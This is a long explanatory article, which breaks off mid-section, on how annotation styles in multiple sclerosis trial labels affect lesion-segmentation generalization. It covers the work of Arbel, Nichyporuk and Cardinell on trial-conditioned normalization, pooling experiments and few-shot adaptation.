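# Tal Arbel on dataset bias, annotation style and generalization in medical imaging

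## Lesion labels, cohort bias and annotation style

Tal Arbel is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal and a member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. Her group develops machine learning methods for medical images, with a focus on neurological diseases. Much of this work involves segmentation, in which a model marks the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of a scan that belong to a structure such as a tumour or lesion. Researchers train the model on scans that people or software have already labelled, and score it against labels of the same kind, called "ground truth". A model that scores well on one hospital's data often scores worse on another's. In 2021 and 2022 Arbel and her colleagues argued that the labels are often part of the cause, although researchers usually attribute the drop to differences in the images, which vary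 with the scanners and patients at each place.

They made the case in three publications. *Cohort Bias Adaptation in Aggregated Datasets for Lesion Segmentation* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper, presented the idea and a method, using brain scans from three clinical trials in multiple sclerosis. *Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Machine Learning for Biomedical Imaging* (MELBA), extended the work to six trials. Brennan Nichyporuk and Jillian Cardinell contributed equally to the 2022 paper, and Arbel is its senior author. She is also the journal's co-founder and editor-in-chief, according to Mila's profile page *Tal Arbel*. *Investigating the Effect of Annotation Styles on the Generalizability* (Cardinell, 2022), a McGill master's thesis under Arbel, covers much of the same ground at greater length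 and with eight trials. In it, Cardinell credits Nichyporuk with leading the 2021 paper and lists Arbel, Douglas Arnold and Sotirios Tsaftaris as supervisors of the 2022 paper. The claims in the two papers therefore belong to the group, not to Arbel alone.

### Lesions and their borders

Multiple sclerosis is an inflammatory disease that destroys myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, in patches of the brain and spinal cord called lesions. On two common types of MRI scan, T2-weighted and FLAIR, lesions appear as bright round or oval spots, from 3 mm to several centimetres across. The clinical review *Multiple sclerosis* describes them as having "demarcated margins", which is a fair description for a radiologist looking for lesions. But someone segmenting a scan has to decide whether each voxel belongs to a lesion, and at that scale the brightness changes gradually across the margin.

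Brightness rises gradually from healthy tissue to lesion, as Nichyporuk and colleagues explain, and the same lesion can look larger or smaller depending on the display contrast. Many patients also have diffusely abnormal white matter (DAWM), which the review *Primary Progressive Multiple Sclerosis* describes as diffuse and subtle brightening. The quantitative MRI study *Normal Appearing and Diffusely Abnormal White Matter in Patients with Multiple Sclerosis* found that DAWM fell between lesions and normal-looking white matter on every measurement. DAWM has no generally accepted definition, so one reader will count some of it as lesion and another will not. The review *A focus on the normal-appearing white and gray matter* reports that even white matter that looks unaltered on conventional MRI can already have lost some myelin and nerve fibres.

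Scan resolution adds a further difficulty, because a voxel that straddles a border records one blended value for the tissue on both sides, which radiologists call the partial volume effect. The trial scans had voxels of 1 × 1 × 3 mm. A round lesion 3 mm across has a volume of about 14 cubic millimetres, less than five such voxels, so practically all of it is border.

### Making labels and comparing them

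For the trials in the 2022 paper, an outside company produced the labels after each trial ended. Its proprietary software drew a first segmentation, and trained experts corrected it. The experts followed a similar protocol across trials, and some worked on more than one, though the software version may have changed between trials. Each scan received a single label.

This semi-manual procedure suits a drug trial, where researchers compare scans of the same patient over time and need consistent outlines. However, the software still influences the final label. Nichyporuk and colleagues note that raters generally delete spots the software marked wrongly but do not look for ones it missed. If the software's threshold is too strict, the corrected label would therefore tend to omit faint lesions.

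To compare a model's mask with the reference label, researchers in this field mostly use the Dice score. For two masks A and B it is

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both A and B) / (voxels in A + voxels in B),

which gives 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no voxel in common. Suppose that one reader draws a tight outline of 100 voxels around a lesion, and another draws a loose outline of 150 voxels that contains the tight one. The Dice score between them is 2 × 100 / (100 + 150) = 0.80. Both readers may be right, because the 50 voxels between the outlines lie on the slope from lesion to healthy tissue. Now let a model reproduce the loose outline perfectly and score it against the tight one. It also gets 0.80, the same as a model that learned the tight style and then wrongly added 50 voxels.

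The effect is larger for small lesions. If the outline of a spherical lesion 10 mm across moves outward by 1 mm, the width of one voxel in the plane of the scan, the volume grows by 73 percent and the Dice score between the old and new outlines is 0.73. For a lesion 3 mm across, the same shift gives a Dice score of 0.36.

### Two hospitals

Nichyporuk and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary hospitals. Hospital A wants to count the lesions of its multiple sclerosis patients, and Hospital B wants to measure their volume. Hospital A's labels end up with more and smaller lesions than Hospital B's. The outline alone can produce such a difference. Where a faint bridge joins two bright spots, a tight outline yields two lesions and a loose outline yields one. Hospital A may prefer to label by hand. Hospital B may have experts correct software output, because it tracks the effect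 of a treatment over time and differences between raters would otherwise hide real changes in volume.

Each set of labels is valid for its purpose, but a model trained on one will score worse on the other, even if the two hospitals have identical scanners. A single model trained on both hospitals' data may draw outlines that suit neither. A third hospital could safely combine its scans with Hospital A's if someone recognized that the two label scans in a similar way.

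The two aims in the example are realistic. In the survey *User requirements for quantitative radiological reports in multiple sclerosis*, respondents rated the number of T2 lesions "highly desired" for diagnosis and their volume only "desired", but reversed the order for prognosis.

### Cohort bias, annotation style and annotation shift

In the 2021 paper, Nichyporuk and colleagues wrote about cohort bias. A cohort is a group of people who share a characteristic, here the patients in one trial. Cohort bias is any systematic difference in a cohort's labels, whether it comes from the patients, the mix of sites and scanners, or the way people labelled the scans. These influences can interact. For example, a rater who knows that a trial enrolled people at a late stage of the disease may mark a doubtful voxel that they would leave unmarked in a milder group.

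By 2022 Arbel and her colleagues had moved the emphasis to annotation style, meaning the systematic way a dataset's labels outline lesions, for example with tight or loose borders, or without the smallest lesions. They trace it to the whole labelling process, including the software, the instructions, the raters' training and the purpose of the study. Pooling trials of the same disease type would make sense if the bias came mainly from the patients, but could be a mistake if it comes mainly from the labelling.

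Random label noise affects a model differently from systematic label bias. If raters stray a millimetre outward on some scans and a millimetre inward on others, a model trained on many scans settles near the middle. If every label in a dataset lies a millimetre too far out, the model learns the same error, and more data from the same source will not correct it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, though it is mainly about bias against groups of patients. It cites earlier work in which models tolerated noise but were affected by even modest bias.

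Research on disagreement between individual raters is more closely related. Many of these studies treat the raters as noisy observers of one underlying truth. Several people usually label the same images, so a researcher can compare the masks and attribute each difference to a person. The trial data don't allow this comparison because each scan has only one label, which mixes the effects of the rater's habits, the software and the protocol.

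Differences between scanners, finally, change the picture and leave the labelling rule alone. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, put this separation into formal terms. They write Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, X for the image and Y for the annotation. Several things can change between the data that a model learned from and the data that it meets later:

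- In a population shift, P(Z) changes, because the patients differ in age, sex or genetics.
- In an acquisition shift, P(X|Z) changes, because another scanner or protocol renders the same anatomy differently.
- In an annotation shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same image would tend to get a different label.

A model remains valid in principle under a population shift alone, as long as its training data covered the kinds of patient it is now used on, but not under an annotation shift, because the rule it learned no longer applies. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to annotation shift without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed. Failing that, somebody may have to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them, which they call tedious. Their example of such a shift is an international project whose health centres follow slightly different labelling policies. ESR's *Label-set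 impact on deep learning-based prostate segmentation on MRI* compared two institutions' labels for the same set of prostate scans and found significant differences, which the scanner could not have caused because the images were the same.

Castro and colleagues also explain why a segmentation model is limited by its labels. Editing an image changes the mask an annotator will draw, but editing the mask does not change the image, so the image is the cause and the annotation is the effect. A model that learns to predict the annotation therefore learns to replicate a particular labelling process, and the training data cannot show whether that process captured the true anatomy.

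### The argument

The reasoning of Nichyporuk and colleagues comes down to three premises and two conclusions:

1. Pathology has no single ground truth that a reader could recover from the scan. Several different masks of the same lesion can be equally valid.
2. The labels of each dataset carry a systematic style, because they all came out of the same labelling process.
3. The image often gives no clue to the style. Two scans that look alike may belong to datasets with different labelling rules.
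4. A score on a new dataset therefore mixes the model's errors with a disagreement between two ways of labelling.
5. Researchers should therefore model annotation styles, and neither ignore them nor try to average them out.

The argument against a single ground truth requires only that the scan doesn't settle where a lesion's border lies, so nobody can use it to prove one of two careful labels wrong. A pathologist with the tissue under a microscope could still say a good deal about where myelin has been lost. Nichyporuk and colleagues accept that for healthy tissue the usual assumption of one truth with some noise around it may be adequate.

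The claims that datasets have annotation styles and that these styles cannot be detected from the images are both empirical. The 2021 paper words the second claim more strongly, stating that the bias "cannot be identified from the image alone". The 2022 paper allows for exceptions and includes a method for styles that depend on something visible in the scan.

One alternative to the recommendation to model styles is to relabel everything under a common protocol. Another is to insist on unbiased labellers. Nichyporuk and colleagues attribute that conclusion to earlier work by Landman and colleagues, but regard annotation biases as unavoidable. Their two hospitals also show why a common protocol may be unwelcome, since labels suited to counting lesions may be poorly suited to measuring volume.

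### Why a model blind to the source cannot solve this

A popular way to improve generalization is to keep a model from relying on where an image came from. In the adversarial version, a second network is trained to predict the source from the first network's features, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. This helps when images differ by scanner, and Nichyporuk and colleagues value such domain-invariant methods for that purpose. The methods can't handle differences in annotation style, as the invented lesion of 100 or 150 voxels shows.

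A model that ignores the source produces the same mask for an image whichever hospital labeled it. Suppose Hospital A's label for a lesion has 100 voxels and Hospital B's has 150. The best even compromise is a mask of about 122 voxels, with its edge between the two outlines, which has a Dice score of 0.90 against either label. More training data cannot raise that score, but a model given the label's source could in principle score 1.0 against both. An ordinary model might infer the source from cues such as a scanner's typical noise and adjust its outline, but training for invariance removes those cues.

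In their survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They call a change in P(Y|X) concept shift, rank it as the most severe kind of shift, and warn that adversarial training may fail under it. Nichyporuk and colleagues take the opposite approach and give the model the identity of each image's dataset as an input. Their method assumes that the labelling rule stays the same within a dataset and that the dataset's identity is enough to select it, which is the kind of assumption Castro and colleagues found missing.

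## What happens when clinical trials are pooled, and how conditioning helps

The best data for studying annotation styles has similar images but different labelling. The six trials in the 2022 paper come close to that. Two trials cover each main form of multiple sclerosis: relapsing-remitting (RRMS), in which attacks alternate with at least partial recovery; secondary-progressive (SPMS), a steady decline that may follow RRMS; and primary-progressive (PPMS), in which the decline begins at onset. Nichyporuk and colleagues call the trials RRMS-A, RRMS-B and so on.

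The team took 390 patients from each trial, 2,340 in total, and used 60 percent for training, 20 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing, or 78 test patients per trial. Cardinell adds that the scans were taken before treatment began, so the drugs cannot have affected them. Each trial used about 80 scanners, and no single scanner could identify a trial. The team also processed all the images in the same way, after which the trials had almost the same distribution of brightness. They kept the outside company's original labels, one per scan. Differences between the original images could still have affected these labels, because the company's software drew its first outlines before this reprocessing.

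### Testing each model on the other trials

The team first trained six versions of the segmentation network nnU-Net, each on a single trial, and tested each one on all six trials. In this table of Dice scores, each row is a model and each column is one trial's test patients.

| Trained on | RRMS-A | RRMS-B | SPMS-A | SPMS-B | PPMS-A | PPMS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRMS-A | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.681 | 0.647 | 0.646 |
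| RRMS-B | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.678 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| SPMS-A | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.645 | 0.647 |
| SPMS-B | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| PPMS-A | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| PPMS-B | 0.669 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.646 | 0.742 |

Some trials are harder than others, so the fair comparison is between models in the same column, which are tested on the same trial. The model trained on RRMS-A falls from 0.784 on its own trial to 0.646 on PPMS-B, but the model trained on PPMS-B scores only 0.742 there. Training on a different trial therefore accounts for 0.096 of the fall, and the rest reflects a harder test set.

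The same RRMS-A model loses almost no performance on RRMS-B or SPMS-A, so new patients at new sites are evidently not enough to make it fail. Disease type does not predict the failures either. On SPMS-B, the SPMS-A model scores 0.679, while the PPMS-A model scores 0.731 and matches the model trained on SPMS-B itself.

### Pooling without telling the model

Adding more varied data, the usual response to poor generalization, mostly lowered performance when the trials were naively pooled. The pooled model had six times as many training patients as the single-trial models but did worse on five of the six trials. On RRMS-B, the score fell from 0.779 to 0.754. Nichyporuk and colleagues attribute this to missing information, since the model cannot predict which style of outline a given scan's label will have.

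The losses also suggest that the scans carried no cue strong enough for the pooled model to recognize their trial and adjust its outlines.

### How conditional instance normalization works

Conditional instance normalization (CIN) supplies the missing information. Vincent Dumoulin, Jonathon Shlens and Manjunath Kudlur introduced the layer in 2017 for artistic style transfer, in which one network repaints a photograph in different painters' styles. Both papers from Arbel's group swap their first names and surnames and cite them as "Vincent et al.", while Cardinell's thesis credits Dumoulin.

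Inside the network, a scan becomes a set of intermediate maps, or channels, which respond to patterns such as edges or bright spots. At a CIN layer, the network treats each channel z of a scan from dataset s in three steps:

1. It subtracts the channel's mean μ(z) over the scan and divides by its standard deviation σ(z).
2. It multiplies the result by a scale γ_s, which it has learned for dataset s.
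3. It adds a shift β_s, also learned for dataset s.

As a formula:

CIN(z) = γ_s × (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + β_s

An invented channel has four voxels, running from healthy tissue to the middle of a lesion, with values 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so step 1 gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If a dataset with tight outlines has a scale of 1 and a shift of −0.5, the values become −1.9, −0.7, −0.3 and 0.9. A dataset with loose outlines might have a scale of 2 and a shift of 0.5, which gives −2.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 3.3. The next operation in the network leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so one voxel keeps its full value for the tight dataset and three do for the loose one.

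The real network has 14 CIN layers with many channels each, so it can learn more complicated differences than a wider or narrower border. All scales start at 1 and all shifts at 0, so the network initially treats every dataset the same way. During training, only scans from dataset s change γ_s and β_s, but every scan changes the remaining weights, so the network can learn what lesions look like from all the data. Cardinell preferred instance normalization to the related batch normalization because batch normalization relies on averages from the training set, which may not suit the scans the model is used on later.

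To segment a scan, the user gives the model the image and the name of a trial. The user can name a trial other than the one the scan came from, so the same scan can receive six different masks.

### Results with the right trial and the wrong one

The trial-conditioned model beat naive pooling on every trial:

| Test trial | Single-trial model | Naive pooling | Trial-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
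| RRMS-A | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
| RRMS-B | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| SPMS-A | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| SPMS-B | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| PPMS-A | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| PPMS-B | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

Conditioning gains 0.006 to 0.035 over naive pooling, but only 0.002 to 0.010 over the single-trial models. It mostly recovers the accuracy lost by pooling, and the extra data add little beyond that, at least when each trial already has 234 training patients. The practical benefit is that one model replaces six.

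When the team gave the model the wrong trial name, some scores dropped again. PPMS-B scans scored 0.744 under their own name and 0.667 under RRMS-A's. This comparison is more informative than the tests of single-trial models because the shared weights had already learned from PPMS-B scans, so unfamiliar images probably don't explain the whole drop. However, the network had never processed those scans with RRMS-A's scales and shifts. Other wrong names didn't lower the scores. RRMS-B scans, for example, scored 0.789 under both their own name and SPMS-A's. The paper later uses such similarities to group the trials.

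An example RRMS-B scan in the paper shows that the annotation styles differ in more than border width. When conditioned on SPMS-B, PPMS-A or PPMS-B instead, the model drew some of the larger lesions too big by RRMS-B's standard and completely missed a lesion near the midline of the brain.

Nichyporuk and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2021, in the first version of the experiment, which used two trials of 1,000 patients each. On the RRMS trial, the single-trial model scored 0.803, the naively pooled model 0.748 and the conditioned model 0.797. On the late-stage SPMS trial, naive pooling barely lowered the score, from 0.793 to 0.789, and the conditioned model scored 0.794.

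### Deleting the small lesions

Real trials differ in more than their labels, so for a cleaner test the team changed only the labels within a single trial. The two papers report the same numbers for this experiment, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

The team took 500 patients from SPMS-A and deleted every lesion of 10 voxels or fewer (30 cubic millimetres, or a sphere just under 4 mm across) from the labels of half of them. Each half supplied 150 training patients, and testing used the original labels. Besides Dice, the team measured an F1 score for small lesions, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the real small lesions with few false alarms.

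| Model | Small-lesion F1 | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels only | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Trained on altered labels only | 0.419 | 0.837 |
| Naive pooling of both halves | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| Conditioned, set to original labels | 0.784 | 0.854 |
| Conditioned, set to altered labels | 0.496 | 0.850 |

The altered labels nearly halved the F1 score, even though the patients and scanners came from the same trial. That score alone could make the second model look like a poor detector, but it had learned exactly the labeling rule it was trained on. Its Dice score barely changed because small lesions contain so few voxels. Annotation style can therefore greatly affect lesion counts while barely changing Dice, the field's usual measure. The conditioned model learned both labeling rules and switched between them on request.

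The pooled model still detected small lesions, with an F1 score of 0.790, but its Dice score fell to 0.797, below that of either model trained on half the data. In 2021 Nichyporuk and colleagues wrote that it "learns to completely ignore the bias" of the altered half, which fits the F1 score. In 2022 they wrote that it "was unable to learn the MSL [missing small lesions] style" and suffered from the conflict between the two styles, which fits the Dice score. Neither reading explains where the overlap was lost. Training on labels without any small lesions lowered Dice by only 0.007, and the pooled model did find the small lesions, so most of the loss must lie in the larger lesions, whose labels nobody had altered. Contradictory labels may have disturbed the training, or the result may have come from one unlucky run.

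The experiment shows that a labelling rule alone can make a model appear to fail, and that CIN can learn such a rule. It does not measure how much of the gap between real trials comes from labelling.

### Could the patients explain it?

SPMS patients tend to have larger lesion volumes than the others, and patients with either progressive form are about ten years older on average than those with RRMS. A trial's name therefore also gives the network information about the trial's patients, so the success of conditioning does not by itself show that the labels are the source of the differences between trials.

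Differences between lesions can make a model fail. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) compared two models trained on different parts of one stroke dataset. One was trained on small lesions, with a median volume of about 1 cubic centimetre, and the other on large ones, with a median of 34. The small-lesion model had a Dice score of 0.57 on small lesions and 0.07 on large ones. The large-lesion model scored 0.82 on large lesions and 0.54 on small ones. The size difference is far larger than one would expect between two multiple sclerosis trials, but the result shows that Dice can collapse without a change in labelling style.

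Cardinell tested the role of disease type. She pooled four trials that had all enrolled RRMS patients, and naive pooling still lowered the score on RRMS-A from 0.784 to 0.737 and on RRMS-B from 0.779 to 0.735. Trial conditioning brought the scores back to 0.779 and 0.777. She also trained a six-trial model that received the disease type instead of the trial name. It scored below the trial-conditioned model on every trial. On SPMS-A it scored 0.744, which was also below the 0.756 from naive pooling.

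Disease type is therefore a poor explanation for these gaps. Patients with the same disease type can differ between trials in age, severity or lesion load, and none of these experiments matched patients on such traits. The images may also have differed despite their similar brightness histograms, since two scans can share a histogram and differ in noise or fine texture.

### How firm are the numbers?

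The papers' tables include no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) used four public brain-scan datasets, and its Dice scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 0.10 to 0.20. If the trial data are similar, with a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 78 patients has a standard error of about 0.017. Two models tested on the same patients can be compared more precisely than that, because a difficult scan tends to lower both scores, but gains of 0.002 to 0.010 over the single-trial models are still too small to rely on. The gaps between trials are more reliable because they are larger, about 0.05 to 0.12, and recur across many pairs. The gains over naive pooling fall in between. They are all in the same direction, but they come from a single pair of trained models.

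A second objection concerns the cutoff used to turn the network's probability for each voxel into a mask. For each model and each trial, the team reported the score at the cutoff that gave the best result. This makes all the models look better than they would in a clinic, which would have to fix the cutoff in advance. It probably also hides part of the style difference, because a lower cutoff widens the outlines and can make a tight style looser.

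The appendix of the 2022 paper therefore adds PR-AUC, which summarizes performance over all cutoffs, and the results show the same pattern. On RRMS-B, naive pooling scores 0.843, the single-trial model 0.866 and the conditioned model 0.878. On PPMS-B, the model trained on RRMS-A scores 0.704, while the model trained on PPMS-B scores 0.828.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because the scans and labels are the property of the companies that ran the trials.

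### Where conditioning failed

The thesis also contains a clear counterexample. Cardinell trained models on only the two SPMS trials, which together had 468 training patients. On SPMS-A, the conditioned model scored 0.696, compared with 0.723 for naive pooling and 0.782 for the single-trial model. On SPMS-B, it scored 0.734, slightly higher than both. During tuning, conditioning had been about 5 percentage points better than naive pooling on SPMS-A, but that advantage disappeared on the test patients.

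Cardinell suggests that two strongly conflicting styles may prevent the network from learning good shared weights and separate parameters at the same time. That can't be true of every pair of trials, because conditioning worked on the 2021 pair, which had 1,200 training patients. On the two PPMS trials, conditioning made little difference, scoring 0.699 against 0.702 for naive pooling on PPMS-A and 0.744 against 0.739 on PPMS-B. Having too few patients may partly explain why it didn't help more.

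The failed model's score of 0.696 on SPMS-A is almost the same as the 0.697 that the six-trial model gets there when it is given the name SPMS-B. The failed model may not have learned SPMS-A's style by the time training stopped, though a mistake in the evaluation would look the same. For anyone with two small datasets, this result is a reason to test conditioning against separate models before adopting it.

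### Evidence from other pooled data

Work on other datasets suggests that the images play a role too. The white-matter study trained its networks on 40 scans and tested them on three multiple sclerosis datasets from elsewhere. Its method made the network discard information about the scanner, an approach that Nichyporuk and colleagues think cannot correct for annotation styles. Dice scores on the three datasets rose from 0.588 to 0.635, from 0.523 to 0.574 and from 0.609 to 0.674. These gains are as large as some of the gaps between trials.

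They did not close the gap to the 0.772 that the method scored on familiar scanners, and the study does not attribute the remaining gap to scanners alone. The datasets had different numbers of raters, who used different tools and protocols. Many of the network's apparent false positives looked like plausible lesions that were missing from the reference labels. The lesions themselves also differed, since those in the training data were of vascular origin.

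Roy, Enam and colleagues (2026), in *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D. to handle Data Distribution Shifts*, offer a rival explanation for why pooling datasets can hurt performance. They found that adding training data from a dissimilar source can lower Dice scores on ultrasound and microscope images. They attribute this to a shift in the data, from differences in factors such as imaging protocols and demographics, and treat label noise as a separate problem. But one of their ultrasound datasets was their own and another came from elsewhere, so the labelling may well have changed along with the images.

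Most multi-centre studies have this difficulty. Molchanova, Cagol and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative study of deep learning for cortical lesion MRI segmentation*, report an F1 score of 0.64 for detecting multiple sclerosis lesions in the brain's cortex at familiar centres and 0.5 at a new one. The new centre had a different make of scanner, its own annotation procedure and a different mix of patients. In heart ultrasound, *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) found that matching the scanner's manufacturer did not consistently improve transfer between datasets, and it lists annotation conventions among several possible reasons. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, examined a collection of 1,034 public datasets. They name inconsistent annotation protocols as a risk of pooling datasets, but they measured duplicate images instead.

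Some researchers want the uniformity that Arbel's group warns about. Phitidis, Smithard and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of training strategies using partially labelled datasets*, pooled 12 datasets to segment stroke lesions and other white-matter damage. They see an advantage in a model that applies one labelling policy everywhere, free of the differing biases of many annotators. This is a sensible aim for research that compares patients across hospitals, but the model will score below its real ability wherever the local labels follow a different policy.

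To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to control the labelling independently of the images. Parikh and colleagues did this with pictures of cells by tinting one group of images and giving all of them coarse, oversized outlines, while the untinted group kept fine ones. The tint gives a model a visible cue to the annotation style, and the trial scans appear to lack such a cue. The direct test for the trials would be to have the labelling company reprocess a sample of PPMS-B scans with the software and instructions it used for RRMS-A, and measure how much of the 0.096 gap remains.

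## Where annotation styles come from, and adapting to a new one

For each trial, a trial-conditioned model learns a separate set of scales and shifts in its CIN layers. Nichyporuk and colleagues compared these sets to see which trials have similar annotation styles.

### Comparing the learned parameters

At each of the 14 CIN layers, a trial has one scale and one shift per channel. The scales form a vector γ and the shifts a vector β. For two trials s and t, the team computed two cosine similarities at every layer:

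scale similarity = (γ_s − 1) · (γ_t − 1) / (|γ_s − 1| × |γ_t − 1|)

shift similarity = β_s · β_t / (|β_s| × |β_t|)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bars give a vector's length. A value of +1 means training moved both trials' parameters in the same direction, −1 means opposite directions, and near 0 means the directions are unrelated.

We need to subtract 1 from the scales before comparing them because every scale starts at 1, where it has no effect. Suppose a layer has two channels, and one trial ends with scales of 1.2 and 0.9 while another ends with 0.8 and 1.1. Training has moved the scales in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine after the subtraction is −1, whereas the cosine of the raw scales is 0.96, which would misleadingly suggest near-perfect agreement.

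Cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so the team also plotted the vectors' lengths and looked for clusters.

The experiment with deleted small lesions shows that the measure responds to labels. The two halves of the data came from one trial and differed only in their labels, yet Nichyporuk and colleagues found very low similarities throughout the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the scan. A useful control would split one trial at random, leave the labels unchanged and measure how much the two sets of parameters differ by chance.

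### Three groups of trials

RRMS-A, RRMS-B and SPMS-A had similar parameters throughout the network, and SPMS-B and PPMS-A formed a second group with similar parameters. PPMS-B weakly resembled the second group but was far from every other trial in some of the plots, so the team treated it as its own group. The trials were more clearly separated by their scale parameters than by their shift parameters.

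The scores of the single-trial models already show much the same pattern, since models from the first three trials do well on one another's patients and poorly on the rest. The parameter analysis therefore adds little about these six trials, but it needs only one trained model, whereas cross-testing needs one for every dataset.

To check the groups, the team pooled trials within each group and trained an ordinary model without conditioning. These are the Dice scores for the two groups with more than one trial:

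| Test trial | Single-trial model | All six trials pooled | Pooled within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRMS-A | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| RRMS-B | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.794 |
| SPMS-A | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| SPMS-B | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.735 |
| PPMS-A | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.714 |

On RRMS-B, training on 702 patients from compatible trials gave a better model than training on 1,404 patients from all six. The gains over the single-trial models are small, from 0.005 to 0.015, but consistent, so extra data does seem to help a little when the labels are compatible. A conditioned model with three sets of parameters, one per group, also came within 0.006 of the trial-conditioned model, which has six, on every trial.

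### Disease type or labelling software?

The groups don't match disease types. SPMS-A belongs with two relapsing-remitting trials, and SPMS-B belongs with a primary-progressive one. This explains why Cardinell's model conditioned on disease type did badly on SPMS-A. It had to use one set of parameters for two conflicting styles.

The four relapsing-remitting trials in the thesis also fall into two groups. The model trained on RRMS-A does as well on RRMS-B as the model trained on RRMS-B, but on RRMS-C it scores 0.664, compared with 0.712 for the model trained on RRMS-C. The models trained on RRMS-C and RRMS-D each do nearly as well on the other trial's patients as on their own trial's.

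Disease type could still affect labels through the raters' expectations. This may contribute to smaller differences, but it cannot be the main source of these groups because it would tend to make trials of the same disease type look alike.

The date of labelling fits much better. Cardinell gives 2007 or 2008 for RRMS-A, RRMS-B and SPMS-A, and 2011 for SPMS-B, PPMS-A, RRMS-C and RRMS-D. The outside company probably updated its segmentation software in between. The match among the five original trials could be luck, because there are only ten ways to split five trials into groups of three and two, and one of them matches the dates. The split between the older and newer relapsing-remitting trials makes luck less likely.

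PPMS-B is the exception, because its labels date from 2007 and should put it in the first group, but it is closer to the second. Cardinell reports that the team learned, after discussions with its industrial partners, that PPMS-B had first gone through an entirely different pipeline and was reprocessed later. This is probably the best evidence that the method can detect differences in how datasets were prepared, because the trial whose parameters stood out turned out to have an unusual history. However, the explanation came after the result, and Cardinell does not say in the thesis whether the other pipeline changed the images, the labels or both.

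The scores suggest that PPMS-B's images also differ. The single-trial models show that PPMS-A and PPMS-B have conflicting annotation styles, yet Cardinell's model trained on just those two trials, naively pooled, almost matched each trial's own model. A network could hardly score that well by applying one compromise style to every scan. The pooled model probably used some feature of the scans or lesions to determine which style to apply. If so, PPMS-B's unusual parameters may partly reflect its images.

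Nichyporuk and colleagues call the labelling process, and the software in particular, the "likely cause" of the differences, while Cardinell writes that the results "confirmed" the labelling protocol and software as a major contributor. Nichyporuk and colleagues' more cautious wording is better supported, because trials run several years apart can also differ in their scanners, patients and available raters, and the trial date is a proxy for all of these.

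### Learning a new style from a few scans

If a style lies mostly in the scales and shifts, a model should be able to learn a new one by retraining only those. Freezing the other weights also limits overfitting, in which a model memorizes a few examples and learns nothing general from them.

Nichyporuk and colleagues tested this in 2021. They had trained a naively pooled model and a conditioned model on one relapsing-remitting trial and one late-stage secondary-progressive trial. They then adjusted only the normalization parameters of each model, using 10 labelled scans from a third trial, SPMS-A. The naive model rose from 0.774 to 0.819. Before the adjustment, the conditioned model scored 0.763 in the late-stage trial's style and 0.806 in the relapsing-remitting style; afterward it scored 0.834. For the conditioned model, choosing the better of the two existing styles therefore gained more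 than the adjustment did (0.043 versus 0.028), and it required no retraining.

The 2022 paper repeats these results and adds two details that weaken them. The team had another 100 labelled scans from SPMS-A for validation. If they used those scans to choose settings or decide when to stop training, a hospital copying the procedure would need far more than 10 labelled scans. The images also came from an older version of the dataset with less thorough normalization, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the images rather than to the annotation style. The retrained parameters did not clearly resemble those of RRMS-A, although the main analysis grouped the two trials together. Nichyporuk and colleagues suggest that 10 scans may be too few to learn the whole style.

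In a stricter test, Cardinell trained the models on four trials and adapted them to RRMS-C with only 5 labelled scans, keeping the original models' training settings. She repeated this with three separate sets of 5 scans and averaged the results.

| Model | Dice on RRMS-C before | Dice on RRMS-C after |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, best existing style | 0.662 | 0.688 |
| Conditioned, new parameters | – | 0.692 |
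| Naive, existing parameters | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| Naive, new parameters | – | 0.682 |

"New parameters" means the scales started again at 1 and the shifts at 0. A model trained on all 234 RRMS-C training patients scored 0.712, so 5 scans closed a little over half the gap. The conditioned and naive models scored almost the same, so conditioning lost most of the advantage it had in 2021.

The starting point affected the masks more than the scores. In Cardinell's example scans, some models marked small lesions that others with nearly equal Dice scores did not. She recommends starting from new parameters unless the new style is known to resemble an old one, because the old style may carry over.

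One of the four original trials, which the thesis calls PPMS-A, was probably PPMS-B. Its score of about 0.745 matches PPMS-B's results elsewhere and is well above PPMS-A's usual 0.70 to 0.71. Cardinell also says she chose the four because earlier software had labelled them, which doesn't fit PPMS-A's date of 2011. If the trial was PPMS-A, the result would count against the software explanation, because a style from 2011 did no better on RRMS-C than the styles from 2007 and 2008.

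### Keeping the old styles

The conditioned model has a clearer advantage on the trials it already knew. Adapting it to RRMS-C adds a new set of scales and shifts and leaves the earlier sets untouched. The naive model has only one set, which the new scans overwrite:

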